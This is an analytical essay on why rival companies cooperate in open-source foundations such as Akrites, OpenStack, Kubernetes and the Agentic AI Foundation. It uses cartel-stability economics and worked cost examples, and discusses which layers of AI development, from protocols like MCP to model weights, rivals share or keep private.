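The Linux Foundation and OpenSSF launched Akrites in June to coordinate companies' work on security flaws in open-source software. Its more than 20 founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, as well as banks and telephone companies. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* gives the members' reasons for joining forces. When dozens of companies scan the same library and each files a report, they overwhelm the maintainers, and every extra company that knows about an unfixed flaw makes a leak more likely. Akrites is meant to give maintainers one confidential partner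 and to act as "maintainer of last resort" when a critical package has no one maintaining it.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that each Akrites member must supply between one and ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on its tier. Twenty members would provide 20 to 200 engineers, worth $4 million to $40 million a year if each engineer costs $200,000 a year. Alpha-Omega's annual budget is just over $7 million. The requirement stops members from leaving the work to each other, although companies outside Akrites will still get the fixes for free.

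Membership might also give companies a private benefit that ordinary security work does not. Their engineers will handle flaws before the public knows about them, and early warning would be valuable to any firm that runs the affected software. Everyone else would then have a strong interest in whether those engineers may use this knowledge to protect their own employers first.

Robinson, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, said in August that he had already received thousands of reports, about 30 per cent of them duplicates. He expected the system to start taking automated reports in September and planned to publish its software for anyone to use.

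Companies also fund security work on their own. IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell in May to protect Red Hat's business customers. Poireault puts its funding at $5 billion, 400 times the March grants, though it may cover much more than repairs to shared code. OpenAI has its own programme for helping open-source projects, Patch the Planet, described in *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026). Firms seem much more willing to pay for security when they can sell it to customers or put their own name on it.

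### Do crises bring in the money?

Companies seem to commit to shared security work after major vulnerabilities. The Core Infrastructure Initiative appeared within weeks of Heartbleed, and the $30 million in pledges came five months after Log4Shell. Interest then faded somewhat. OpenSSF's board shrank from 28 people in 2022 to 20 in 2025, and Cisco, Intel, Meta and Oracle had directors in 2022 but not in 2025. Some of those companies may have moved to a cheaper membership tier instead of leaving.

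But crises only partly explain why firms fund this work. OpenSSF started four months before the SolarWinds attack became public, and its technical grants grew more than sixfold in 2025 without a new emergency like Log4Shell. Google and Microsoft have kept funding Alpha-Omega since 2022. Emergencies seem to attract new donors and large pledges, while the steady money comes from a few firms that have good reason to pay even in years without a crisis.

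The 2026 grants differ again because the donors acted on a trend. They announced the $12.5 million in March, seven months before the year's most public scare. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits using AI, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Many sites went down or limited access that week. Quintin (2026) used the episode to argue for more funding in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, written on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

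Several of the donors make the models that find the flaws, so they knew what was coming and could expect some of the blame. But their commitments are still short. In May, Alpha-Omega began funding the security engineers for six months, and it has since renewed the programme for another six. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, one of the host organisations, says the work needs sustained funding.

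## Why some foundations last and others fail

Alpha-Omega has funded its security engineers six months at a time, whereas most of the Linux Foundation's top-level founding members were still on its board 18 years later. To explain such differences, it helps to consider separately how long the legal body, the software and the cooperation between firms last.

A foundation's legal body and its software can both outlast the cooperation among its members. The Symbian Foundation, through which phone makers shared an operating system, began winding down its work in November 2010. It later described itself as a licensing entity "with no permanent staff". The legal body still existed and Nokia was still developing the software, but the cooperation had ended.

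### A definition and four measures

A foundation is durable over a given period if several independent firms keep funding its work and contributing to its public output, and if the work would continue after any one of them left. By this definition, a foundation with only one remaining sponsor is not durable, even if its software is healthy.

Four measures help show whether a foundation meets the definition. The first is renewals, the share of one year's members that pay again the next year. A simple count can mislead, because members can renew at a cheaper tier. Canonical and Red Hat did this at the OpenStack Foundation, now the OpenInfra Foundation. The foundation's *New Members Have Collectively Deployed Hundreds of OpenStack Clouds* lists both as platinum members, and a later list has them as gold.

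The second measure is the number of firms that contribute code, since a firm can pay dues for years without doing any of the work.

The third factor is the largest firm's share of the work, which researchers should measure project by project. Hundreds of companies have contributed to OpenStack, yet *Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* (2022) found evidence of domination by one company in over 73 per cent of OpenStack's code repositories. Dominated projects were less likely to survive. However, one of the study's five patterns of dominance is "last remaining", so in some cases one firm probably became dominant because the others had left.

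The fourth and most demanding measure is whether the work continues after the founder leaves. Many foundations can't yet be judged on it because their founders are still there.

### When members have reason to stay

The economics of cartels offers a way to work out whether a group of firms will stay together. Members of a cartel restrict their output to raise the price, while firms outside it sell at the same price without restricting theirs, and so earn more. A member therefore has a reason to leave, but d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) pointed out in *On the stability of collusive price leadership* that its departure also lowers the price at which it can sell.

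They called a cartel internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. Let π_d(k) be a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and π_c(k) an outsider's profit. The two conditions are:

- internal stability: π_c(k − 1) ≤ π_d(k)
- external stability: π_d(k + 1) ≤ π_c(k)

The first condition has k − 1 in it because a firm that leaves will face a cartel with one member fewer.

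The same conditions apply to the five firms that share a component, with costs in place of profits. If n firms split the $12 million bill, each pays $12/n million, while a firm outside the group loses $3 million to private patches and missing features. With four or more members, no member gains by leaving, because each pays $3 million or less. If four firms are already members, the fifth would pay $2.4 million to join, $600,000 less than it loses outside, so all five join.

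| Members | Each pays ($ million) | Gain from leaving if an outsider loses $3 million | Gain from leaving if an outsider loses $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Each newcomer also lowers what the others pay. When the fifth firm joins, the other four save $600,000 each, so they have good reason to recruit it and keep it happy. These savings may partly explain why Cloud Foundry's vendors, in the case OConnell describes, waited for a provider they could have outvoted.

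A group of three would be unstable, because each member could save $1 million by leaving. A foundation therefore does better to start with enough firms than to add them one at a time, which may be why so many announce a long list of founding members at launch.

Cartels also want outsiders to join, but they don't become more stable as they grow, because a bigger cartel makes it more profitable to stay outside. In a worked example by d'Aspremont and colleagues, the only stable cartel has three members, however many more firms the industry has. In the five-firm example, growth makes a foundation more stable because members' costs fall while an outsider's loss stays the same. The example probably overstates this effect, since a bigger group may write better software and so reduce outsiders' losses. Real dues also depend on a firm's tier, so a newcomer's money usually increases the budget instead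 of reducing other members' dues. Engineering work fits the example better than dues do.

### When only two firms pay

If a firm loses only $2 million by staying outside, the group needs six members to bring each one's share of the $12 million cost down to that amount. There are only five firms, so each pays $2.4 million and could save a net $400,000 by leaving.

Suppose one of the five firms leaves. The remaining four pay $3 million each, so a second firm leaves, and then a third. The last two pay $6 million each. If one of them left, the other would give up on the shared version, because paying the whole $12 million bill would cost more than a private version at $10 million. The firm that left would then have to spend $10 million on its own version too. Both therefore stay, though each pays three times what the free riders lose.

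A member whose exit would end the project can't leave and keep using it for free, so it weighs its dues against losing the project. Alpha-Omega seemed to be in roughly this position in early 2022, when Google and Microsoft were its only funders.

The five firms couldn't keep everyone in by threatening to close the project if anyone left. The remaining four would still rather pay $3 million each than $10 million, so nobody would believe the threat. Even if they did close it, the harm would be gradual, because a firm could keep using the last published version for a while.

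### Alliances that keep their results

An alliance that reserves its results for members has a different reason to last. Suppose any firm without the component loses $4 million a year in business, which the firms that have it divide equally. Three members pay $4 million each for the component and together take $8 million from the two outsiders, or about $2.7 million each, so each member's net cost is about $1.3 million.

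If a fourth firm joined, each member's share of the bill would fall by $1 million, but its gain from outsiders would fall by $1.7 million. The three members would refuse to admit the fourth firm, even though it would be far better off inside. Such an alliance can be very stable, since nobody wants to leave and the members decide who joins. It may also attract antitrust regulators.

Open-source foundations can't profit this way because outsiders get the code anyway, but they sometimes limit influence by capping membership tiers. The OpenStack Foundation allowed only eight platinum and 24 gold members, and the Agentic AI Foundation similarly limits its top tier today.

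### Forking as a way out

The right to fork can make a foundation more stable by letting dissatisfied members leave with the code. Firms risk less by contributing if they can continue the work elsewhere, and whoever runs the project has a reason to compromise. OpenTofu and Valkey show that the threat of a fork is credible, at least against a company that changes a licence on its own.

But a fork also divides the people who share the work. If two of the five firms fork the component, and each version costs as much as the original, those two pay $6 million each instead of $2.4 million, so they would fork only if they were very unhappy. The three remaining firms pay $4 million each. That is more than the $3 million they would lose as outsiders, so they have a reason to stop paying as well. One fork can therefore leave both groups too small to hold together, though the two versions can often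 copy each other's fixes, which reduces the damage.

A fork is most dangerous when it splits the contributors roughly in half. If only a few leave, the original project can go on as before, and if nearly everyone leaves, the cooperation continues under a new name.

Firms can also leave for a rival project without forking the code. Citrix gave up its own version of OpenStack to concentrate on CloudStack, a competing open-source system, according to *Cooperation among competitors in the open-source arena* (2016). The change was related to OpenStack's poor integration with Amazon's interfaces. Some Citrix developers kept contributing to OpenStack.

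### What it costs to resign

The Linux Foundation's agreement for the PyTorch Foundation lets a member withdraw at any time on ten business days' written notice. The member loses its votes and must stop calling itself a member. It gets no refund and still owes any unpaid fees. A platinum member that left six months into its two-year commitment would presumably still owe the rest of its $700,000.

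After the first term, membership renews every year unless the member gives at least 30 days' notice. Renewals eventually follow the calendar year, and the Linux Foundation must announce fee increases by 15 October. Members then have about six weeks to decide whether to stay at the new price.

These terms protect the budget for a year or two, but the agreement does not oblige members to supply engineers. A company can move all of its programmers to other work at any time and remain a platinum member. The Linux Foundation also will not make up the difference if dues fall. The charter bars the board from committing more than the fund has raised, and frees the Linux Foundation from any obligation that the fund's money does not fully cover.

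### How often companies leave

Researchers have studied company departures from OpenStack more closely than those from almost any other project. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Turnover of Companies in OpenStack*, analysed code changes in 18 versions, surveyed developers about why their companies had left, and modelled which companies were most likely to leave. About 12 per cent of the companies in each version had left by the next, and in the later versions more companies left than joined.

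Companies most often left OpenStack for internal reasons that neutral governance can't do much about: they had either achieved their goals or failed to. *Commercial Participation in OpenStack* (Zhang, He and Zhou, 2022) quotes a developer from a firm called Aeode, who said that its "commercial efforts to make a public cloud were ultimately unsuccessful".

The companies that left OpenStack had generally contributed less intensively than those that joined at the same time and stayed, though to a similar range of repositories. The share of companies leaving therefore overstates the share of work lost. But a departure can still end a project that depends on one company. Rackspace started quark, a networking project, in OpenStack's seventh version, and the project became inactive after Rackspace withdrew in the 15th.

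*Who Will Stop Contributing to OSS Projects?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined company contributions to the Linux kernel from 2005 to 2023. It counted a company as gone once it had not contributed for longer than its longest previous break, a method from the turnover study of OpenStack. On average, 302 companies contributed each year and 35 stopped. About one in six of those that stopped had been among the top fifth of contributors.

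| | Linux kernel | OpenStack |
|---|---|---|
| Companies leaving | About 12% a year | About 12% per version, or roughly 23% a year |
| Peak number of companies | 361 in 2016 | 222 in the 14th version, also in 2016 |
| Dominance by one company | Absent from most parts of the code | Present in over 73% of repositories |

The yearly figure for OpenStack assumes a new version every six months. If these rates applied equally to every company, 53 per cent of the kernel's companies would still be contributing after five years, compared with 28 per cent of OpenStack's. The comparison is rough, partly because the researchers inferred developers' employers from their email addresses. In a check of 50 kernel developers, they got about 87 per cent right.

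Linux has lasted despite losing hundreds of corporate contributors, because others kept arriving. The number of companies contributing each year rose until 2016, even though dozens left annually. To last, a foundation needs to replace the members it loses.

The kernel study also found that companies that stopped contributing tended to be smaller and to have contributed less in their first three months. Qin and colleagues used such early signs to predict which companies would stop, and were right 71 per cent of the time. Starting in a part of the code that one company dominated made no significant difference to whether a company stopped.

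### OpenStack after its sponsors cut back

Rackspace and NASA created OpenStack in 2010, and many companies hoped to use it to compete with Amazon's cloud services. In July 2015 Intel and Rackspace announced a joint centre to make OpenStack more attractive to large businesses. *Intel Pulls Out of OpenStack Effort It Founded with Rackspace* (Darrow, 2017) reported that Intel stopped funding the centre in April 2017, although someone close to the project said the money was supposed to last through 2018. About 30 Rackspace employees had two weeks to find other jobs within the company. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Cisco and Mirantis had all cut OpenStack staff in the previous six months.

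Accounts differed on how large the cuts were. Computerworld's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Mirantis cut OpenStack staff* reports that Mark Shuttleworth, the founder of Canonical, a competitor of both companies, claimed HPE had dismissed its entire OpenStack team and Mirantis about 300 developers. HPE called this exaggerated, and Mirantis put its own figure below 100. Rackspace told the trade publication Light Reading that fewer than 10 per cent of its employees who worked on OpenStack code were leaving.

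The longer-term decline is clearer. The number of companies contributing fell from 222 in the 14th version to 86 in the 24th, about five years later, by the count of Zhang and colleagues. (A diagram in the same article gives 250 for the 14th.)

OpenStack then recovered somewhat. It says about 500 contributors from 100 organisations worked on its 33rd version, 2026.1, though some of those organisations, such as the BBC's research department, are not technology vendors. The next version came out on 30 September 2026, according to OpenStack's *2026.2 Hibiscus* (2026).

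Broadcom's purchase of VMware in 2023 helped the OpenInfra Foundation. Broadcom raised the price of VMware's software, which competes with the foundation's OpenStack, and some customers looked for an alternative. The foundation's *Resilience for a Changing World* reports that OpenStack now runs on more than 55 million processor cores, a record, and that membership revenue rose by a net $300,000 in 2025.

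The 55 million cores running OpenStack measure its use, and people can use it without helping to maintain it. In surveys, contributors most often had trouble getting anyone to review their code, while maintainers struggled to find time for reviews. The foundation has also given up its independence. Price (2025) announced in March that both boards had unanimously approved its plan to join the Linux Foundation. One of the OpenStack foundation's goals for 2026 was to break even.

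By the four measures, OpenStack is durable but much diminished. About 100 organisations still contribute to it, including Rackspace, its corporate founder.

### Symbian and Kubernetes

The Symbian Foundation did much worse. In June 2008, Nokia offered about €264 million for the 52 per cent of Symbian Limited it did not own, so it could give the operating system to a foundation (Nokia, 2008). AT&T, LG Electronics and Motorola were among the companies that announced the foundation with Nokia, and it began work in 2009.

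By November 2010 Samsung and Sony Ericsson had withdrawn their support for the Symbian Foundation. The Fonecast's *Nokia taking over Symbian development, leaving the Foundation to handle licensing* (2010) quotes the foundation's director, Tim Holbrow, who blamed "a seismic change in the mobile market" and a change of focus among the board members that provided funding. PocketGamer.biz's *Nokia pledges support for Symbian as Foundation scales back* quotes Nokia's Jo Harlow, who said Symbian's future "does not depend on the existence of the Foundation". But in February 2011 Nokia chose Microsoft's Windows Phone as its main smartphone system.

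The stability conditions would not have predicted that phone makers would leave Symbian, because they take the costs of staying and leaving as fixed. Phone makers left because Google's Android gave them another operating system at no charge, and customers preferred it, not because they wanted to use Symbian for free. In the five-firm example, if a better component became available for $1 million a year, all five firms would leave a previously stable group.

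Google released Kubernetes in 2014 and gave it to the new Cloud Native Computing Foundation the following year. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services based on it, and their customers expect ordinary Kubernetes programs to run on any of them. Each company would therefore lose a lot by letting its own version drift from the shared one. OpenStack's sponsors, by contrast, had less reason to stay involved once their cloud businesses failed.

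Google still contributes to Kubernetes, so nobody knows how the project would fare without the company. Amazon and Microsoft would have the money and a strong motive to continue the work.

### When a founder leaves

The programming language Rust provides some evidence of what happens when a founder leaves. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Rust from 2009 and laid off much of its Rust team in August 2020. Németh and Wachs (2025), in *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, studied nearly 30,000 developers and 40,000 Rust projects from 2015 to 2022. They estimated that weekly code changes fell by 9 per cent immediately after the layoffs and the growth trend declined by 0.6 percentage points.

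Mozilla's developers had made only 1.1 per cent of the changes in the first half of 2020, so even if all of them had stopped, the direct loss would explain only about an eighth of the drop. Their true share was probably somewhat higher, because the researchers identified them by their Mozilla email addresses. Former Mozilla employees and their close collaborators returned fairly quickly, but developers with weaker connections to Mozilla did less or stopped, and fewer newcomers arrived.

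Németh and Wachs conclude that Mozilla's support had signaled that Rust was good and would last. If so, the departure of a founding sponsor does harm mainly by making other people less confident in the project. A foundation with several well-known sponsors should suffer less when one leaves, because the others still reassure newcomers. Rust now has such a foundation, with Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the main contributors. However, the evidence comes from a single departure, in the first year of the pandemic.

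### The foundations nobody studies

Most research on foundations covers those that lasted long enough to attract attention. This creates survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from successes without checking whether the failures had the same features.

Suppose 100 foundations start, 90 of them with neutral governance, and 20 survive, including 18 with neutral governance. A researcher who studies only the survivors finds that 90 per cent had neutral governance and may conclude that it helps foundations survive. But 72 of the 80 failures, also 90 per cent, had it too, so in this example neutral governance makes no difference to survival.

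The withdrawal studies avoid part of the problem because they include the companies that left. But the researchers chose Linux and OpenStack partly because they were large and well known. Symbian failed, but it was also famous, and a fund that five companies started and quietly abandoned two years later would leave far less evidence. The rising number of projects at the Linux Foundation doesn't measure how many of the older ones have become inactive.

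A better study would apply the four measures for ten years to every foundation and directed fund launched in a given year, whether or not it succeeded. Without such a study, the argument that neutral governance makes cooperation last relies mainly on firms' reasons to stay and a few well-documented examples.

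## Which parts of AI development rivals share

Rival firms have kept working together on Linux and Kubernetes because they all need the software and mostly compete on other things. The same is true of parts of AI development. A developer writes training software with a framework such as PyTorch and runs it on a large dataset to produce a model's weights. Evaluations measure what the model can do, other software runs it for users, and protocols let it work with outside tools and other AI systems.

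| Layer | Usual arrangement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training frameworks | Rivals build them jointly | PyTorch |
| Software that runs models | Often joint, with some tools from single firms | vLLM (joint), Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM |
| Protocols for agents | One firm starts them, then rivals govern them jointly | Model Context Protocol |
| Data | Mostly private | Records of how programmers work |
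| Evaluation | Public tests, private decisions about release | Terminal-Bench |
| Model weights | Private, or published by one firm | Claude (private), Kimi K3 (published) |

### Software, data and tests

Even a company that trains its model alone relies on other people's software to run it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven programs that can run the model, whose weights Meta released in October. They include Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Apple's MLX, and vLLM, which the PyTorch Foundation hosts. When Red Hat joined the Agentic AI Foundation, it named vLLM as one of the projects it helps lead.

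Model developers have good reason to improve this software, because customers choose a model mainly for its answers and price, and slow software makes any model more expensive. Meta wrote code for SGLang, another of the seven programs, that runs individual operations 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast on Nvidia and AMD chips. On one AMD chip the whole system became only 3 per cent faster, but a company that spends $100 million a year running models would save about $3 million.

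Rivals share training data less than any other part of AI development. According to a Hugging Face write-up cited in Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026), Muse Spark Open's training drew on "real developer workflows", such as long debugging sessions. A competitor could learn far more from those records than from a description of them. Publishing data also shows copyright owners exactly what a developer copied. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complains that American labs face many more restrictions on training data than foreign labs do, according to International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026).

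Developers publish scores on common tests so that customers can compare models, but each decides alone whether its model is safe enough to release. Meta, for example, judged the safety of Muse Spark Open by thresholds in its own framework. It also matters who owns the tests. Muse Spark Open scored 89.2 on MCP-Atlas, a test of how well models use outside tools, which was higher than every rival Meta listed. MCP-Atlas comes from Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in 2025. The score may well be fair, but rivals have more reason to trust a test from a company that none of them partly owns.

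### How the Model Context Protocol works

An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks such as searching a company's files or booking a meeting. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common set of rules for connecting AI applications to such tools.

1. The owner of a tool writes a small program called an MCP server, which makes the tool available.
2. An AI application connects to the server and asks what it offers. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
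3. The application passes this list to the model along with the user's request.
4. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, such as the date of a meeting and who should attend.
5. The application sends these to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.
6. The model reads the result, then answers the user or calls another tool.

None of these steps depends on which company made the model. Connecting six applications to 10,000 tools could need 60,000 separate connectors without a common protocol, but only 10,006 implementations with one, because each application and each tool has to support the protocol only once.

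AI companies can share the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and still compete to sell the model that uses it best. The MCP-Atlas benchmark tests this skill by giving a model a task in plain language and access to 220 tools on 36 servers. The model must choose which tools to call and in what order.

### Why rivals prefer a common protocol

A private protocol could give an AI company exclusive tools, but only if toolmakers support it. Suppose five AI companies have 20 million users each. A connector costs a toolmaker $30,000 a year, and the toolmaker earns a tenth of a cent for each user it reaches. If every AI company has its own protocol, each connector brings in only $20,000, so the toolmaker builds none and no company gets the tool. With a common protocol, one connector reaches all 100 million users and brings in $100,000, so the toolmaker builds it and every company gets the tool. Each company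 is better off sharing the tool with its rivals than not having it.

The result changes if one company has 80 million users and the other four have 5 million each. A connector for the biggest company now earns the toolmaker $80,000, while a connector for any of the others earns only $5,000, so the toolmaker builds only the first. The biggest company gets the tool to itself and has good reason to keep its own protocol.

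Anthropic had far fewer users than OpenAI or Google, so it had a lot to gain from a common protocol. It developed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for its own teams and published it in November 2024. A year later there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported the protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025).

OpenAI's support for MCP is harder to explain, since ChatGPT had the most users. But OpenAI had tried its own plugin system for ChatGPT in 2023 and dropped it about a year later. Adopting MCP gave it access to thousands of tools that others had already connected. Toolmakers save work too. When Infobip, which sells messaging services, joined the foundation, it said that agents could find and use its services through MCP without manual integration.

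### The Agentic AI Foundation's first year

An AI company that builds its products around a competitor's protocol runs the same risk as the vendors that relied on Terraform. Anthropic reduced that risk by donating its Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched on 9 December 2025.

Two other companies contributed projects at the launch. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, donated goose, which runs agents on a user's computer and connects them to tools through MCP. OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a convention for a text file of instructions for coding agents working on a project. More than 60,000 open-source projects were using it, as were coding agents that compete with OpenAI's, including Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI. OpenAI said it donated the format partly so that no single company would control it as more people adopted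 it.

The foundation grew from 49 members at launch to 146 in February 2026 and 190 in May. Announced newcomers account for 140 of the 141-member increase, so few members, if any, can have left. The Linux Foundation announced 43 new members in May, including 12 associate members such as the US Army, Sandia National Laboratories and Consumer Reports. It says the total had passed 300 by November.

The members include direct competitors from several countries. Huawei and the French open-weight lab Mistral AI joined in February. The members named at launch, in February, and in May did not include Meta. No member had belonged for a full year at the start of December 2026, so it is too early to judge the foundation by its membership renewals.

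The number of projects rose from three to ten.

| Project | Came from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | Connects AI applications to tools and data |
| goose | Block | Runs agents on a user's own computer |
| AGENTS.md | OpenAI | Gives coding agents a project's instructions |
| Agent2Agent | Google | Lets agents on different platforms exchange tasks |
| agentgateway | Solo.io | Routes and secures traffic between agents, tools and models |
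| Agent Router | Tetrate and Bloomberg | Directs requests to different model providers |
| Agent Skills | Anthropic | Packages instructions and scripts for agents to load when needed |
| Open Responses | OpenAI | Gives different companies' models a common interface |
| OpenEnv | Hugging Face | Standardises the settings in which agents practise tasks during training |
| OpenSandbox | Alibaba | Runs agents and their code in isolation |

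The last four projects joined on 22 October 2026. All four were already open source, so the donations changed only who governs them, as the Korean forum post *AAIF에 Agent Skills, Open Responses, OpenEnv, OpenSandbox 합류해 프로젝트 10개로* (2026) points out. The rise from three projects to ten therefore shows how much existing software the companies have placed under neutral governance, but gives little indication of how much new software they have written together.

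Donors also benefit when their own designs become the standard. Open Responses follows the interface that OpenAI's customers already use. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* that developers can easily move programs from OpenAI to any provider that supports Open Responses, and back again. This makes it easier to leave OpenAI, but developers can also switch a program written for a rival's model to OpenAI with few changes. Easy switching benefits a company that expects developers to choose its models over rivals' in most cases.

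OpenEnv goes further into model development than the other nine projects. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in an environment, such as a simulated office computer, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. OpenEnv gives environments a common interface, so a developer can use the same environment with different training systems. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) quotes a Hugging Face engineer as saying that Microsoft, Reflection and Meta's PyTorch team were among those that had built and used OpenEnv. A lab can still keep its most useful environments private, much as a company can use MCP for tools that only its own staff can access.

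### Why weights are harder to share

None of the foundation's ten projects is a model or a dataset, and Osborne found no models among earlier donations to the Linux Foundation either.

Many firms can each contribute a little to shared code, but model weights come from long training runs that are expensive before anyone knows how good the result will be. The partners would have to agree in advance on the data, the size of the model and the skills it needs most, and then share the cost of the run.

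The sums are also far larger than foundations handle. International Business Times put Meta's capital spending for 2026 at up to $145 billion, about 500 times what the Linux Foundation expected to spend in 2025. Much of that pays for data centres with many uses, so training a single model costs much less, but it can still cost many times a directed fund's budget.

Firms also lose one of their best reasons to contribute, which is to avoid maintaining private patches. A company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purpose) has no easy way to get its changes into the original, so it has to repeat the work when the next model comes out.

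But the commercial problem is bigger than any of these. If five labs shared a $1 billion training run equally, each would pay $200 million and save $800 million. A lab that earns $10 billion a year from its own model would be worse off if sharing cost it more than 8 per cent of its sales. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so they could easily lose more than that if their rivals had the same model.

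This objection is much weaker for companies that only use AI. Banks don't win customers by owning a language model, just as they don't win them with workflow software, so they could reasonably share the cost of a model that suited them all.

### Attempts to train and merge models together

Groups have trained models jointly. In 2022 more than 1,000 researchers worked on BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, as part of BigScience, a project coordinated by Hugging Face. Volunteers divided up the data preparation, design and evaluation, but the training was a single run that took almost four months on 384 chips in a French public supercomputer.

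BLOOM showed that a large group can make the decisions a training run requires. It is weak evidence that rivals could do the same, because French public bodies provided the computing time, worth about €3 million, and the participants had no competing products to protect. Within a year Meta had a much smaller model that performed better, and BigScience never trained a successor of similar size.

Companies have also trained models together, as Nvidia and Mistral did with Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model released in 2024. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips and Mistral from models, so each benefited from the other's success.

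Contributors can also split up the training run. Thirty contributors provided computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect completed in 2024. Each site trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps, then the sites averaged their changes and continued from the result. Rivals could in principle pool their chips this way, though here the contributors supplied computing power and Prime Intellect decided what to train.

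Model merging comes closer to how programmers work on shared code. Several groups start from the same weights, train their copies separately and then combine the changes. If a parameter has the value w₀ in the original, w₁ in one group's copy and w₂ in another's, a simple merged value is:

w = w₀ + a(w₁ − w₀) + b(w₂ − w₀)

The numbers a and b set how much of each group's change to keep. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50, a law firm's training raises it to 0.60, and a hospital's separate training lowers it to 0.46. If a and b are both 1, the merged value is 0.56, because the hospital's decrease cancels part of the law firm's increase.

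Programmers have similar conflicts, but they can read both versions of the code and decide which is right. Nobody can tell from the value 0.56 whether the model has become worse at law or at medicine, so someone has to retest it on everything it is supposed to do. The groups also need to start from the same model, which someone has to train first.

In 2023 the computer scientist Colin Raffel proposed developing models like open-source software, with communities contributing small changes and merging them. The best example so far is FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published with academic collaborators in 2025. Each data owner trains an extra module alongside a fixed copy of a public model. The modules then combine into one model, and an owner can later withdraw its module without retraining the rest. On average, the combined model did 41 per cent better than the public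 one.

FlexOlmo weakens the claim that models can't take separate contributions. However, its researchers assembled the data themselves to approximate what private owners might hold, so they did not have to persuade competitors to take part. Better merging would make a shared model easier to build, and the banks might use it, but better merging would not give OpenAI or Anthropic a reason to share the product they sell.

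### Who controls a published model

A company that publishes a model's weights lets others use the model but gives them no say in how it develops. Meta alone controls Muse Spark Open on all four tests of neutral governance. It owns the name, which products built on the model have to display. It also wrote the licence, chose the people who trained the model and decided when it was ready.

The Muse Model License lets developers adapt the model or include it in their own software for free, but a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. The licence also forbids military and critical infrastructure uses, so it does not meet the open-source requirement that people may run a program for any purpose. Many news reports still called the model open source.

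A dissatisfied company can keep its copy of the weights and train it further, but this is a much weaker threat than a fork of Terraform or Redis. OpenTofu's backers could improve the code gradually from where HashiCorp left it, whereas a company that wants to keep up with Meta's next model may have to pay for a major training run of its own. A large host would also remain bound by Meta's licence.

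### Why Meta and Moonshot published weights

Meta changed course twice in 2026. It had published the weights of its earlier Llama models, but in April Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the new model would be proprietary. Meta said it withheld the weights because of safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. On 10 August it released the small Muse Glimmer models and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 as well. In an essay that day, Zuckerberg argued that American open models were critical to challenging Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot, Fortune (2026) reported.

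Meta had already released version 1.3 by the time Muse Spark Open came out on 15 October. It had declined to say whether it would open version 1.3, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, then said Meta would keep releasing good open models but not its strongest.

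Safety probably explains part of the delay, since Meta gave the model extra safety training before publishing it. Wang's rule could also reflect a concern for safety, because the strongest model may be the most dangerous. But a company might adopt the same rule to protect its best product, and the licence terms for large hosts also protect Meta's sales.

Meta's position in the market meant it had fairly little to lose by publishing. It earns most of its money from advertising and began selling access to Muse Spark only in July. The model did worse than the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta marketed it as a cheaper alternative, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*. European regulation added little incentive because the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act does not cover frontier models, as Constantin notes.

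Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 as an open model in July 2026, even though its models are its main product and it has no advertising business to support it. The argument about weights implies that such a company would keep its models private. Kimi K3 scored 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, compared with 76.4 for Muse Spark Open.

A small lab can gain more business by publishing its model than it loses. Suppose publishing costs a lab a fifth of its sales, because other companies host the model more cheaply, but brings in $100 million from customers who would not otherwise have tried it. A lab with $200 million in sales would gain a net $60 million, while one with $10 billion would lose $1.9 billion.

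Moonshot also had less to protect because so many other open models were available. Without the October releases from Meta and the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). A lab that kept a similar model private would have had to persuade customers to pay for it when they could download a competitor's. American companies were already turning to cheap Chinese models to cut their AI bills.

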